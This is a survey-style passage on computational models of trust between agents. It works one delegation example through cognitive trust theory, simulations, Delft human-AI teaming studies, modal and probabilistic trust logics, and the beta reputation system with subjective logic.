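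The kind of failure can matter too. If B refuses the urgent job immediately, A loses a little time, perhaps worth 0.2. If C botches the job, A loses the full 0.9. As long as A believes that B never botches anything, it can delegate to B without exceeding its limit, but not to C. A's degree of trust in each is still the same, but B's failure would do less damage.

The paper does not say how to set the limit, so a designer has to choose a number, as with Marsh's risk value.

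A high degree of trust can also rest on poor evidence. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the unsupported part of trust "faith", and they count a decision as rational only if the trustor's beliefs are well founded and its trust exceeds the perceived risk. They consider a trustor over-confident if it overrates the trustee, or if it judges the trustee correctly but accepts too much risk. An over-confident agent checks too little and leaves too many decisions to a trustee that cannot handle them. An overly suspicious agent misses good partners, interferes with their work and specifies the task in so much detail that they cannot use their skill. It may also put too many resources into investigating them. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise stopping the search for evidence when the next piece would take more resources to obtain than it is worth.

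### Simulations with contract nets

Tracking several beliefs takes more information than counting successes, so it is only worthwhile if it leads to better decisions. *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness* (Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2005) used simulations to test whether it does. In a contract net, an agent announces a task, other agents offer to do it, and the first agent chooses one of them.

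Each simulation had six agents. Each agent had a single level of willingness and a separate ability for each type of task. Its willingness determined how many times it attempted a task, up to ten, and its ability determined how likely each attempt was to succeed. The environment could also make a task easier or harder for an agent. An agent usually needed three successful attempts to complete a task, and the agent that had delegated the task then received one credit.

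The researchers compared several ways of choosing a partner. A "statistical" trustor spent the first half of the simulation learning how often each agent succeeded and then picked the one with the best record. A "cognitive" trustor did not learn but received the true values for ability and willingness, and in one version also for the environment. Other trustors looked only at ability or only at willingness, and one chose at random.

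The cognitive trustors did best in a harder version of the experiment, in which an agent needed five successful attempts. Falcone and colleagues ran 250 simulations with 100 tasks.

| Basis for choosing a partner | Score |
|---|---|
| Chance | 26.2 |
| Ability only | 40.6 |
| Willingness only | 48.0 |
| Past success rate | 49.9 |
| Ability and willingness | 57.1 |
| Ability, willingness and environment | 61.4 |

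Using either part alone gave worse results than using the success rate, but using both gave better results. Adding the environment improved the results further, which supports the distinction between internal and external trust.

The comparison favored the cognitive trustors, however, because they knew the values that produced the outcomes. The researchers call the basic result "rather predictable", so they added errors to this information. The cognitive trustor still beat the statistical one with errors of up to 40%. Rough knowledge of these values can therefore be more useful than an accurate record of overall outcomes, at least when conditions keep changing. The simulations do not show how an agent would obtain that knowledge, because all the agents made honest offers and the researchers left learning by cognitive trustors to future work.

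The simulations also do not test the formula of 2000, because the cognitive trustor combined its information with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts linked by weighted influences. The formula's product would often be wrong in this simulated world. An agent with an ability of 1.0 and a willingness of 0.2 makes only two attempts, so it can never reach three successes, but the formula gives it a trust of 0.2. B, with an ability of 1.0 and a willingness of 0.8, would make eight attempts and always succeed in a neutral environment, although the product is only 0.8.

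Further experiments added practical complications:

- When agents had to save time, a cognitive trustor that accepted the first sufficiently trustworthy offer still beat the statistical one.
- When better agents charged more, the trustor that weighed trust against price earned the most. Always choosing the cheapest agent gave the worst results.
- When a trustor could withdraw a task and delegate it again, it helped to prefer agents that reported often on their progress.

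Like the theory, the price experiment deals with trust first and costs afterwards. Falcone and colleagues criticise Marsh for making costs and utility part of trust itself and for giving the environment no role.

### An agent that learns the parts

In *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, Hübner, Lorini and colleagues built an agent that had to work out the parts of trust from experience. The agent took part in an art appraisal simulation used to compare trust models. Appraisers know some periods better than others, so they ask each other for opinions on paintings. Accurate appraisers attract more clients and earn more money.

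The agent's program follows the definition closely. The agent first checks that appraising the painting is one of its current goals. It believes that another appraiser will act if that appraiser has answered more than 90% of the agent's requests. It believes that the appraiser can help if the appraiser seems sincere and has an accuracy score above 0.5. The agent's degree of trust is the lower of the two values, not their product.

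The researchers removed each belief in turn to test whether both were useful. They ran four versions of the agent together with four honest appraisers, one cheat and two "lazy" appraisers, which claimed to be experts but never delivered an opinion. The complete version earned the most on average over ten runs. The version that considered only ability kept asking the lazy appraisers as often as the honest ones.

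In one respect, this is better evidence than the contract nets provide, because the agent estimated both parts itself. But the researchers had included lazy appraisers, the very agents that a check on willingness detects. They limit their conclusion to "certain types of agents". The complete version finished in the second-place group against the leading entrants from a 2008 competition.

Under the same rules, the agent in the delegation example would choose C. B accepted only 80% of its jobs, which is below the 90% cut-off, so the agent would not trust it at all. C accepted every job, and if its accuracy score is 0.8, the agent trusts it at 0.8. If the two cut-offs were exchanged, the agent would trust B and reject C. Separating the parts breaks the tie, but the choice depends on cut-offs that the programmers set by hand. In this example, those cut-offs also lead to a worse decision than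 asking B first, which gave a 96% chance of success. A strict rule against unanswered requests makes more sense in the art simulation, where a lazy appraiser accepts a request and then does nothing.

### When the trustee is a person

Carolina Centeio Jorge and her colleagues at Delft University of Technology have applied the model to teams in which a machine has to decide how far to rely on a person. They call the machine's belief about the person's trustworthiness "artificial trust". Its two main parts are whether the person can do a task and whether they will do it.

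Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), in *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented and tested beliefs about competence, willingness and dependence in teams of people and AI. The main difficulty is that there is no independent measure of how trustworthy a person is. Researchers who define trustworthiness, choose the measurements and design the task may get results that only reflect their own assumptions. The Delft group suggests judging a model by comparing the results of its decisions with those of agents that always trust, never trust or choose at random.

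A machine can observe only behaviour. Researchers in this field call the observable signs *manifesta* and the hidden qualities behind them *krypta*. In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues simulated agents that judge strangers by their category. The Delft group looked for signs in individual people's behaviour.

In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024), 54 participants each spent a ten-minute session in a simulated supermarket on a two-dimensional grid. Two simple artificial agents, X and Z, kept asking for products, and the participant could help one of them at a time. After accepting a request, participants could bring the product, give up, or lie that they had collected it. A delivery earned 10 points for both the participant and the team. A lie also earned the participant 10 points, but the team lost 5. Giving up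 deducted 5 from each.

The researchers looked for signs of ability, benevolence and integrity, three qualities from a well-known model of trust in organisations. They treated speed as a sign of ability, helping one agent more than the other as a sign of benevolence towards it, and lies and abandoned tasks as signs of a lack of integrity. To make participants differ, the researchers let one group see every product from a distance, told another that X was a friend and told a third that their pay depended on their personal score. Afterwards, all participants rated themselves on the three qualities.

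The overall self-ratings matched behaviour fairly well. Their correlation with the share of X's requests that a participant completed was 0.5. For the separate qualities the match was weaker:

- Self-rated benevolence had a correlation of 0.3 with favouring X.
- Self-rated ability had a correlation of −0.2 with the time taken per task, so people who rated themselves as more able tended to be slightly faster.
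- Self-rated integrity had a correlation of only 0.1 with honesty. Hardly anyone lied or gave up, so the experiment could not really test integrity.

Most participants concentrated on the game. When the researchers asked about their goals, 39 said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, and 34 said they had tried to collect them as fast as possible. About half had picked products that looked easy or were close by, and only two had set out to help X in particular. Some did not regard the agents as teammates. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that strategy, together with the benefits and drawbacks of each task, mattered most.

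This finding complicates the calculation for B, because setting B's willingness at 0.8 assumes that its two refusals reflect a general tendency. If B refuses when a job takes too much effort for the reward, its willingness could be 1.0 for an easy job and close to zero for a hard one. The formula allows for different values because each belief concerns a particular action and goal, but A then cannot estimate B's willingness by averaging over ten different jobs.

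The Delft group later used a working trust model in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with 120 participants, reported in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025). This model adds competence and willingness instead of multiplying them. Both values start at 0 and change in steps of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, and the total must stay between −1 and +1. The robot relies on a person for a task only if its trust and its confidence in that trust are both above set thresholds.

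Adding competence and willingness avoids one of the problems in Marsh's model, where two negative values multiply to give a positive one. But it also lets a high value for one make up for a low value for the other. A person with a competence of 0.8 and a willingness of 0 gets a total of 0.8, where the product would be 0. The update rules also blur the distinction between the two. A lie about the location of a critically injured victim lowers both by 0.4, although lying doesn't show a lack of skill.

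The experiment tested how the robot should communicate its trust in participants, not whether its trust values were accurate. Participants trusted the robot more and were more satisfied when it explained its trust in them. Showing the trust value as a graphic without an explanation had no such benefit.

The group also studied whether a machine should consider what people want to do. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (2024), Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues planned an experiment in which a robot takes on the rescue tasks its human partner likes least. Centeio Jorge's dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), reports that people want artificial teammates to consider their willingness to do a task, but only when the situation is not critical. In urgent or high-stakes work, they cared most about efficiency.

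An agent that followed these preferences would weigh the parts differently for the two jobs in the delegation example. For the routine job, it would respect B's reluctance and perhaps choose C. For the urgent job, it would choose whichever agent was most likely to succeed. Centeio Jorge also suggests that machines ask their teammates directly about competence and willingness, because both are hard to infer from behaviour. B may well know whether it will accept the next job, while A can only guess from the last ten jobs.

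## Logics of trust with and without mental states

Marsh's model and that of Castelfranchi and Falcone both produce a number. Logicians instead state in a formal language what must be true for one agent to trust another, so that a person or program can derive the consequences. Some built on Castelfranchi and Falcone's informal list of beliefs, while others left beliefs out.

A modal logic adds operators such as "agent A believes that", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Most modal logics interpret these operators using possible worlds, so that A believes a statement if it is true in every world compatible with A's information. Model checking automatically determines whether a system, given a description of it, satisfies a formula.

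### A goal and three beliefs

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, define trust with four ingredients: a trustor i, a trustee j, an action α and a goal φ. Castelfranchi was one of the authors. Agent i trusts j to do α in order to achieve φ if all of the following are true:

| Condition | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prefᵢ Eventually φ | i prefers futures in which φ eventually becomes true |
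| Capability | Belᵢ ¬Afterⱼ:α ⊥ | i believes that j can do α |
| Power | Belᵢ Afterⱼ:α φ | i believes that φ will be true after j does α, however that turns out |
| Willingness | Belᵢ Prefⱼ Doesⱼ:α ⊤ | i believes that j prefers to do α here and now |

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. No action can make a contradiction true, so "after j does α, ⊥ holds" means that j cannot do α, and adding ¬ in front means that j can. The symbol ⊤ stands for something that is always true, so the last formula means only that j does α.

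If i trusts a seller to send a product, then i wants the product and believes that the seller is able to send it, that i will have it once the seller sends it, and that the seller intends to send it. A seller can have the capability to send the product but lack the power to get it to i, for example when the parcel is posted to the wrong address or during a postal strike. Herzig and colleagues note that power arguably also requires knowledge, since a thief cannot open a safe without knowing the combination, but they leave this out of the definition.

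Trust defined this way is all or nothing. In a later version of the logic, an agent that trusts another also believes that its own goal will be achieved, so it cannot trust someone and still think they might fail. In the delegation example, A therefore trusts neither B nor C. B might refuse, so A does not believe that B intends to do the job. C might botch it, so A does not believe that C will get the result whenever C tries.

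The logic can state this difference, and it leads to different verdicts. Nygren (2015), in *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments*, a bachelor's thesis at Linköping University, adds formal definitions of three ways of not trusting:

- *Lack of trust*: the trustor has the goal but does not hold all three beliefs.
- *Distrust*: the trustor believes that the trustee lacks the capability, the power or the intention.
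- *Mistrust*: the trustor believes that the trustee can and will do something that brings about the opposite of the goal.

A merely lacks trust in B, because B may well intend to do this particular job. C has the power to do the job only if an attempt could not fail, so if A concludes from C's record that any attempt might fail, A believes that C lacks the power and, by Nygren's definition, distrusts C. This is strict, since one botched job in a thousand could have the same effect. Herzig and colleagues mention a milder version, in which the action only has to raise the probability of the goal, but set it aside for simplicity.

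The definition has no numerical parameters, and it is the same for routine and urgent jobs because the logic records only that A has the goal, not how much the goal matters.

Herzig and colleagues call this *occurrent trust*, because it concerns one action here and now. *Dispositional trust* concerns what a trustee would do under certain conditions. The trustor need only have a potential goal, one that it does not rule out having some day. It believes that from now on the trustee will be capable, have the power and be willing whenever those conditions hold. For example, a seller might be willing to send goods whenever it believes that the customer has ordered and paid. If the trustor acquires the goal and believes that the conditions hold, occurrent trust follows as a theorem.

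If B refuses jobs only under certain conditions, dispositional trust suits B better than a willingness of 0.8 does, because A can then trust B with every other job. But A first has to discover those conditions. Herzig and colleagues call them "nonlogical" and give no general account of how to find them. The designer has to supply them, just as the designer of a numerical model has to supply the parameters.

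### Reputation as a group's belief

The same paper defines reputation as dispositional trust held by a group. An agent has a reputation in a group for doing α to achieve φ if φ is a potential goal of the group and the group believes that the agent will be capable, have the power and be willing under the right conditions.

A group's belief here is what its members publicly accept. Each member believes that the group holds the belief, but may privately disagree with it. This fits Jøsang's remark that someone can trust a person despite that person's bad reputation. The group's goals include its norms, standards and values. Reputation requires a relevant goal, so a colleague's habit of drinking coffee after lunch, even if everyone knows about it, is not part of the colleague's reputation unless it matters to the group. Herzig and colleagues admit that this restriction is debatable.

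They compared their definition with five other models of reputation on eight criteria. eBay's model met only one, being the result of a collective process. Regret, which takes account of an agent's social position, included ability, and FIRE included intention. None of the five included power. Only their own definition meets all eight criteria, as expected, since the criteria come from it. Still, the comparison shows what a single score leaves out. A group could hold that B is able but not always willing and that C is willing but not always successful, whereas a star rating would probably give both the same score.

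### Time and goals on an internet forum

Nygren's thesis compares three logics that formalise Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. The first is the later version of the logic by Herzig, Lorini, Hübner and Vercouter. The second is by Demolombe and Lorini, and the third is by Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen.

Nygren rejected the third logic before the main comparison. In that logic, an agent that is capable of an action is already about to perform it, so beliefs about its intention add nothing, and B, which can do every job, could never refuse one. For trust, the logic also requires that it be public between trustor and trustee that the trustee will act. This requirement is meant to exclude cases like that of a burglar who relies on a secretary to stay in another room while he empties the safe. Nygren replies that someone who leaves home in a hurry can trust a roommate to feed the cat without any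 agreement.

The remaining two logics were used to describe an internet forum whose moderators want high-quality discussion threads. A moderator trusts a user if they believe the user's post will make the thread good, and mistrusts a user if they believe the user is posting to vandalise it.

Demolombe and Lorini's logic can express goals only for the next moment. Suppose a moderator wants a thread to be good and also wants the forum to become the largest on its subject. The logic represents the second goal as a goal for the next moment. It also merges the two goals, so that the moderator wants both at once, although they might accept a poor thread for the sake of growth. The logic by Herzig and colleagues has operators for "always" and "eventually", which keep these goals separate. It can also express the goal of keeping threads good permanently, and a lasting disposition to trust a particular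 user. Without such a disposition, moderators have to judge a reliable user again with every post.

Nygren concludes that a logic of trust has to model time accurately, especially how goals relate to time. The example supports this, but it is a single scenario worked out by hand, and Nygren notes that it may be possible to add the missing operators to the other logic. The forum example also provides little evidence about refusals, because moderators judge users only after they have posted, so whether a user is able and willing to post is never in doubt.

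Nygren also tried to express the forum in a Horn fragment, a restricted language of if-then rules that programs can often process more efficiently. The fragment could express the rule for inferring trust, but not the rules for inferring distrust or a disposition to trust.

### Degrees of trust in PRTL*

Neither logic in Nygren's forum comparison lets A express that it is 80% sure of B. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) introduced one that does, probabilistic rational temporal logic (PRTL*), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*.

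PRTL* describes the world as a stochastic multiplayer game. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities can represent the effects of a broken component or an unpredictable environment. Agents see only part of the state, so an agent's belief is a probability distribution over the states the game might be in. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each action and observation.

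Huang and Kwiatkowska add agents' mental states to the game. Each agent has a set of goals, which may conflict, and a single intention. Goals are abstract attitudes such as selflessness, while an intention is a strategy that determines the agent's next action. The game can therefore change when agents act or when they change their goals or intentions. *Preference functions* give the probabilities that A assigns to B's possible goals and intentions in each state of the game, based on experience, social norms and similar knowledge.

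The two main trust operators correspond to Castelfranchi and Falcone's core beliefs. To check whether A's trust in B for a task reaches a given value, they work as follows:

- *Competence trust* takes the intention, out of all those available to B, that gives the task the best chance of success.
- *Disposition trust* takes the intention with the worst chance, but only out of those that B might actually form.

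Both operators do this for every state that A considers possible, then average the results, weighted by A's belief in each state.

Two further operators express dependence. A *strongly depends* on B if A's disposition trust reaches the required value but A's belief that the task will get done otherwise does not. A *weakly depends* on B if A is better off relying on B than doing nothing.

With these operators, B and C get different values. C always accepts and succeeds with probability 0.8, so its competence trust and disposition trust are both 0.8. B's competence trust is 1.0 because B succeeds whenever it intends to do the job. B's disposition trust depends on how the designer models the refusals.

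| Candidate | Competence trust | Disposition trust |
|---|---|---|
| B, if it might refuse in any state | 1.0 | 0 |
| B, if it has goals that make it accept with probability 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first row, refusing is one of the intentions that B might form in every state. Disposition trust considers only the worst intention, so a 1% chance of refusal would have the same effect as a 99% chance. In the second row, B's goals determine whether it accepts, and the average includes A's uncertainty about which goals B has. If A requires a disposition trust of 0.7, A rules B out in the first model but not in the second, although B's record is the same in both.

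Huang and Kwiatkowska illustrate the logic with a game from a presentation by Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the $15 into $40 and can either share it equally or keep it all. A selfish Bob would keep the money, so a selfish Alice would not invest, yet most people do invest in experiments. In PRTL*, Alice can check the following formula before deciding:

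DT≥0.7(Alice, Bob) sharing

Alice's trust in Bob's willingness to share is at least 0.7. Her trust rises when Bob shares and falls when he keeps the money, so good experiences lead her to invest.

Huang and Kwiatkowska say that this helps to explain why people depart from the standard economic prediction. The example shows that the logic can represent such behaviour, but it includes no data on what people believe. The threshold is also a choice, and they say that the right one depends on the context. If Alice cared only about expected money, she would invest whenever the probability that Bob shares is above 0.5, since 0.5 × $20 equals the $10 she already has.

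The designer therefore has to supply numbers for the probabilities of the game, the preference functions and the threshold before PRTL* can be used to calculate what follows from them.

PRTL* also drops one of Herzig and colleagues' conditions. Its agents have goals, but neither trust operator requires A to want the task done. Alice could have a disposition trust of 0.9 that Bob will drink coffee after lunch without wanting him to. Castelfranchi and Falcone would call this a prediction. For the same reason, urgency alone does not change A's trust in B or C, though A could apply a higher threshold to an urgent job.

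### What a computer can verify

Huang and Kwiatkowska wanted programs to check statements about trust automatically. Such a program could detect overtrust, for example, by checking whether Alice's trust in Bob is higher than the rating he has earned from an agency. But they show that the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every PRTL* formula and every system. The problem remains undecidable even if the formulas concern only one agent's beliefs.

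Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in an extended paper with the same title, explain that the difficulty arises because an agent's beliefs and trust depend on everything it has observed so far. The structure that a program has to examine therefore branches without end. The game between Alice and Bob has only five states, but probability can be distributed over them in infinitely many ways. In a longer game, each new observation can produce a distribution that has not occurred before. Some infinite problems can be solved by finite methods, but no such method works for the whole of PRTL*.

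The 2017 paper identifies three restricted versions for which algorithms exist.

| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Formulas cover only a limited number of steps | At least as hard as PSPACE, at most exponential time |
| One agent's trust, with no trust about trust and no probabilities of future trust | PSPACE-complete |
| Only complete trust, in tasks that stay done once they are done | Polynomial time |

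Problems in PSPACE need memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, but the known algorithms for the hardest of them can take exponential time, which is much less manageable than polynomial time. But the fastest version gives up the degrees of trust that distinguish PRTL* from earlier logics, so it can check whether A will come to trust B completely but not whether A's trust will reach 0.7. Huang and Kwiatkowska left building a working tool to future research.

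### Trust as dependence between components

In *Trust as Dependence*, Singh (2011) doubts that a general account of trust should refer to mental states. Theories like Castelfranchi and Falcone's assume that the trustor has beliefs and a plan that includes the trustee. Singh argues that in many systems this plan is tenuous or can be identified only by making strong assumptions about the agents. He treats trust as a connector in a software architecture. Programmers have long described how one component relies on assumptions about another, and he uses trust to describe the same kind of reliance between independent agents.

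Trust always has a condition in this account. The formula T(r, u) says that the trustor depends on the trustee for u if r happens. A customer trusts a merchant, for example, to deliver if the customer pays. The formal model simply lists, for each moment and each pair of agents, what one trusts the other to bring about under which condition. Most of the meaning comes from 21 postulates about how such statements fit together. These are five of them:

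| Postulate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | u → ¬T(r, u) | Once the goods arrive, the customer no longer trusts the merchant to deliver them |
| Activation | T(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → T(s, u) | Once a customer has paid for a coffee, payment is no longer a condition for getting it |
| No conflict | T(r, u) → ¬T(r, ¬u) | Nobody trusts a merchant both to deliver and not to deliver |
| Combination | T(r, u) ∧ T(s, u) → T(r ∨ s, u) | A driver trusts a mechanic to repair the car whether the driver brings it in or has it towed |
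| Persistence | T(r, u) lasts until r or u is true | A customer who has not paid does not lose trust because nothing has arrived |

Singh compares the postulates to the rules of probability, which limit which beliefs can go together but do not determine what anyone should believe. Under two other postulates, trust should fall after a failure and rise after a success. The details depend on the application, and the logic itself has no numbers. Singh suggests that one could add degrees of trust by weighting the possible courses of events.

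A commitment is the counterpart of trust. Under one postulate, if a merchant commits to delivering on payment, the customer trusts the merchant to do so. Under the converse postulate, if the customer trusts the merchant to deliver, the merchant has made a matching commitment. Not every system has to satisfy both. Singh also describes *misplaced trust*, in which the trustee does not deliver. If the trustee never made a commitment, nobody can accuse it of non-compliance.

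Singh's logic can distinguish B from C by their commitments, without referring to intentions. Suppose A trusts each of them to do a job when asked. A's trust is misplaced if B refuses or if C botches the job, but only C had made a commitment. However, the logic would describe C in the same way as an agent that accepts a job and then changes its mind. If the designer adopts the postulate that trust requires a commitment, A cannot trust B until B has accepted the job. That would be a sensible rule here, because B never botches a job it accepts.

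Singh applies the theory to an insurance claim. The driver, John Doe, reports an accident to a call centre, which sends him to a garage, while a consulting firm handles the claim for the insurer. An earlier diagram of this process showed the steps each company takes but omitted Doe. Singh first identifies who depends on whom, and then which commitments would support that dependence. Doe would not trust just any mechanic, but if the insurer commits to getting his car repaired, he has a reason to trust a mechanic it has approved, or at least has less to lose if the mechanic fails. The example shows how a designer could use the logic, but Singh did not build or test a system.

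### Trust as a direct relation between agents

Taddeo regards trust as a property of a relation, but other researchers made it a basic relation in the model and used it to check systems automatically. In *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues give every agent a list with one stored value for each other agent. A later state of the system is *accessible* for A with respect to B if A's value for B is the same there as it is now. A trusts B to bring about φ if φ is true in all accessible states other than the present one.

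The size of the stored value does not matter in this definition. If A's value for B is 0.1 in both states, the second state is just as accessible as if the value were 0.9 in both, so a high value does not mean high trust. "Trust" here refers to a pattern among states, and the definition does not require A to have beliefs or goals.

An earlier version of the logic adopted Singh's completion postulate, so A could trust B to do a job only while the job was not yet done. This led to a paradox. If A trusts B to do the job, the job is done in every accessible state, and in each of those states A no longer trusts B to do it. By the logic's definition, A therefore trusts B to bring it about that A does not trust B to do the job. Drawel and colleagues dropped the postulate to avoid this, so agents also trust one another to bring about things that are true anyway, which the researchers consider less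 important in practice.

The new logic can express trust by a whole group and trust that passes along a chain. If A trusts B to bring it about that B trusts C with a job, A has *propagated trust* in C. A program checks such formulas by translating them and the system into CTL, a standard logic with efficient checking methods. The translated system is less than three times the size of the original.

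Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022) added degrees of trust in *Quantitative Group Trust*. They point out that agents may join a system only briefly, which leaves others little time to collect data about them, so their logic counts states instead. The degree of A's trust in B is the share of accessible states in which B brings about the result. If there are ten accessible states for B and ten for C, and each agent does the job in eight of its ten, A's trust in each is 0.8.

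The trust value does not show why the job fails in the other two states. A designer could label those states "refused" for B and "botched" for C, and then express the difference in the logic as a fact about the system, but it would still not be part of what trust means in the model. Bentahar and colleagues say that their logic leaves out the trustee's ability, which they intend to study later.

Counting states gives each one equal weight, however likely it is, so the result also depends on how finely the designer describes the system. If the designer splits one of B's two failures into a refusal in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon, the job gets done in 8 of 11 states and A's trust falls to 0.73, although B's behaviour has not changed.

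The logic handles combinations more carefully than Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula. For candidate D, with 0.8 for both willingness and skill, the formula gave a single value of 0.64, while the logic's postulates correctly imply a range from 0.6 to 0.8.

Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, object that logics of this kind take trust relations as given. They consider it unrealistic to assume that a designer knows in advance who trusts whom, and want agents to work this out from the current situation. By their definition, one agent trusts another with a task if the first can verify that the second has the ability and knowledge to complete it, and the second intends to do so. Their example is a delivery vehicle with an excellent record but a nearly empty battery, whose past deliveries are weak evidence that it can make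 the next one.

This approach again separates B's problem from C's, because B may lack the intention and C may lack the ability, but it doesn't model the trustor's beliefs the way PRTL* does. Ability and knowledge can be checked against a model of the system, but the set of intentions is fixed in advance. Akintunde and colleagues say that finding out what an AI system intends is an open problem. A would therefore already have to know whether B intends to do the job in order to verify its trust in B.

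## The beta reputation system and subjective logic: trust as an estimate from evidence

Most of the logics need someone to supply the trustee's intentions before agent A can work out whether to trust it, but a statistical model needs only a record of what the trustee has done. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed such a model in *The Beta Reputation System* for online markets, where legal action often costs more than the contract is worth. After each transaction, the two parties rate each other, and a central service adds up the ratings and publishes a score for each party. Jøsang and Ismail considered most earlier reputation systems ad hoc and took their own formula from textbook statistics.

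### From a record to an estimate

B completed 8 of its 10 jobs, but its true success rate need not be 0.8. An agent that succeeds 70% or 90% of the time could easily have the same record, and so could one that succeeds half the time, with some luck. The *beta distribution* shows how plausible each possible rate is. It is a curve over all the rates from 0 to 1, and its height at any rate p is proportional to

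pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ

Here r is the number of good outcomes and s the number of bad ones. The expression is the chance that an agent with success rate p would produce exactly that sequence of outcomes. For B's record, the curve is about seven times as high at 0.8 as at 0.5. With no record, r and s are both zero and the curve is flat, so every rate is equally plausible.

To get a single number, the system takes the average of all the possible rates, weighted by the height of the curve. This average has a simple formula:

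Estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The estimate for both B and C is 9/12 = 0.75. It is below 0.8 because the formula in effect adds one good and one bad outcome to the record, which moves the result towards 0.5. The shift gets smaller as the record grows. With 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones, the estimate is 81/102 = 0.794.

A longer record also makes the curve narrower. After 10 jobs, there is still a 12% chance that B's true success rate is below 0.6. After 100 jobs with the same share of successes, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

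Jøsang and Ismail estimate 0.8 from an example with seven good outcomes and one bad one. They call this the most likely value, but it is the mean of the beta distribution, which peaks at 7/8, or 0.875.

Ratings can also be mixed, so a half-satisfied customer can add 0.5 to both r and s. For display, the system can convert the estimate to a scale from −1 to +1, on which B scores 0.5.

The basic system cannot distinguish B from C, because two refusals and two botched jobs both give s = 2. Jøsang describes an extended version for more than two outcomes. He uses it for grades from "mediocre" to "excellent", and it shows whether an average score comes from ten average ratings or from five very good and five very bad ones. The outcomes could equally be "completed", "refused" and "botched". If A starts by assuming that half of all jobs end in success and a quarter in each kind of failure, it gets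 these estimates:

| Candidate | Completed | Refused | Botched |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

That is enough for A to ask B first if refusals come early and botched jobs are discovered late. But the model forecasts outcomes without explaining them by what B wants or what C can do.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A stranger gets an estimate of 0.5, and so does an agent with 50 good outcomes and 50 bad ones. Marsh's zero has a similar ambiguity. *Subjective logic*, which Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence, separates the two cases by writing the record as an "opinion":

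Belief = r / (r + s + 2)

Disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three values always add up to 1. An opinion also includes a *base rate*, the probability that A would assign if it had no evidence. The estimate is then

Estimate = belief + base rate × uncertainty

With a base rate of 0.5, this gives the same estimates as the beta formula.

| Good and bad outcomes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
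|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 and 2 (B and C) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.794 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.5 |

An opinion contains the same evidence as the two counts, and A can convert either into the other. "Belief" here means a share of the evidence, whereas for Castelfranchi and Falcone it is part of a mental state. In 1996, Jøsang had distinguished "passionate" entities such as people from "rational" ones such as machines, but the formulas treat both alike. Researchers now also apply the beta model to language models.

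### Old evidence and other agents' reports

A trustee can change, so old outcomes may poorly predict how it will do its next job. Jøsang and Ismail therefore include a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. Before adding a new rating, the system multiplies the existing totals by this factor. At 1, old ratings keep their full weight, and at 0, only the latest rating counts.

Suppose the factor is 0.9 and B refused its two most recent jobs. The refusals count as 1 and 0.9, which makes s = 1.9. The eight completed jobs are older, so they count as only 4.61 in total. B's estimate falls from 0.75 to 5.61/8.51 = 0.66.

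A may also hear about B from a witness, W, who says that B completed only 2 of 10 jobs. How much this should count depends on A's opinion of W as a source. Subjective logic *discounts* the report with three formulas, in which the subscript 1 marks A's opinion of W, and 2 marks W's opinion of B:

Belief = b₁ × b₂

Disbelief = b₁ × d₂

Uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

If W has given A three accurate reports and no false ones, A's opinion of W is a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.4. W's opinion of B is a belief of 0.167, a disbelief of 0.667 and an uncertainty of 0.167. After discounting W's opinion of B by its own opinion of W, A has a belief of 0.1, a disbelief of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.5. If A had no other evidence about B, its estimate for B would be 0.35, compared with W's estimate of 0.25.

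If A distrusted W completely, the result would be pure uncertainty. A would ignore W's report but would not conclude the opposite. Jøsang mentions the argument that an enemy's enemy is a friend, but thinks such reasoning quickly becomes very complex because it can involve several levels of deception.

A *combines* opinions by converting them back into counts and adding them. W's discounted report adds 0.4 good outcomes and 1.6 bad ones, so the ten jobs W reported count as two. With A's own record of 8 good and 2 bad, the totals are 8.4 and 3.6, and the estimate for B is 9.4/14 = 0.67. Without discounting, the totals would be 10 and 10 and the estimate would be 0.5.

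Adding counts is valid only if the reports are independent. If another witness merely repeated what A had said about B, A would count its own ten jobs twice. Its estimate would rise to 0.77 and its uncertainty would fall from 0.167 to 0.091 without any new evidence. Jøsang therefore says that agents should pass on only their own experience.

### What the designer has to choose

The counts come from data, but someone has to decide what counts as a good outcome. The designer also sets the base rate, the forgetting factor and the *prior weight*, which is the number 2 in the formulas. A higher prior weight makes the estimate move more slowly away from the base rate. The general formula is

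Estimate = (r + prior weight × base rate) / (r + s + prior weight)

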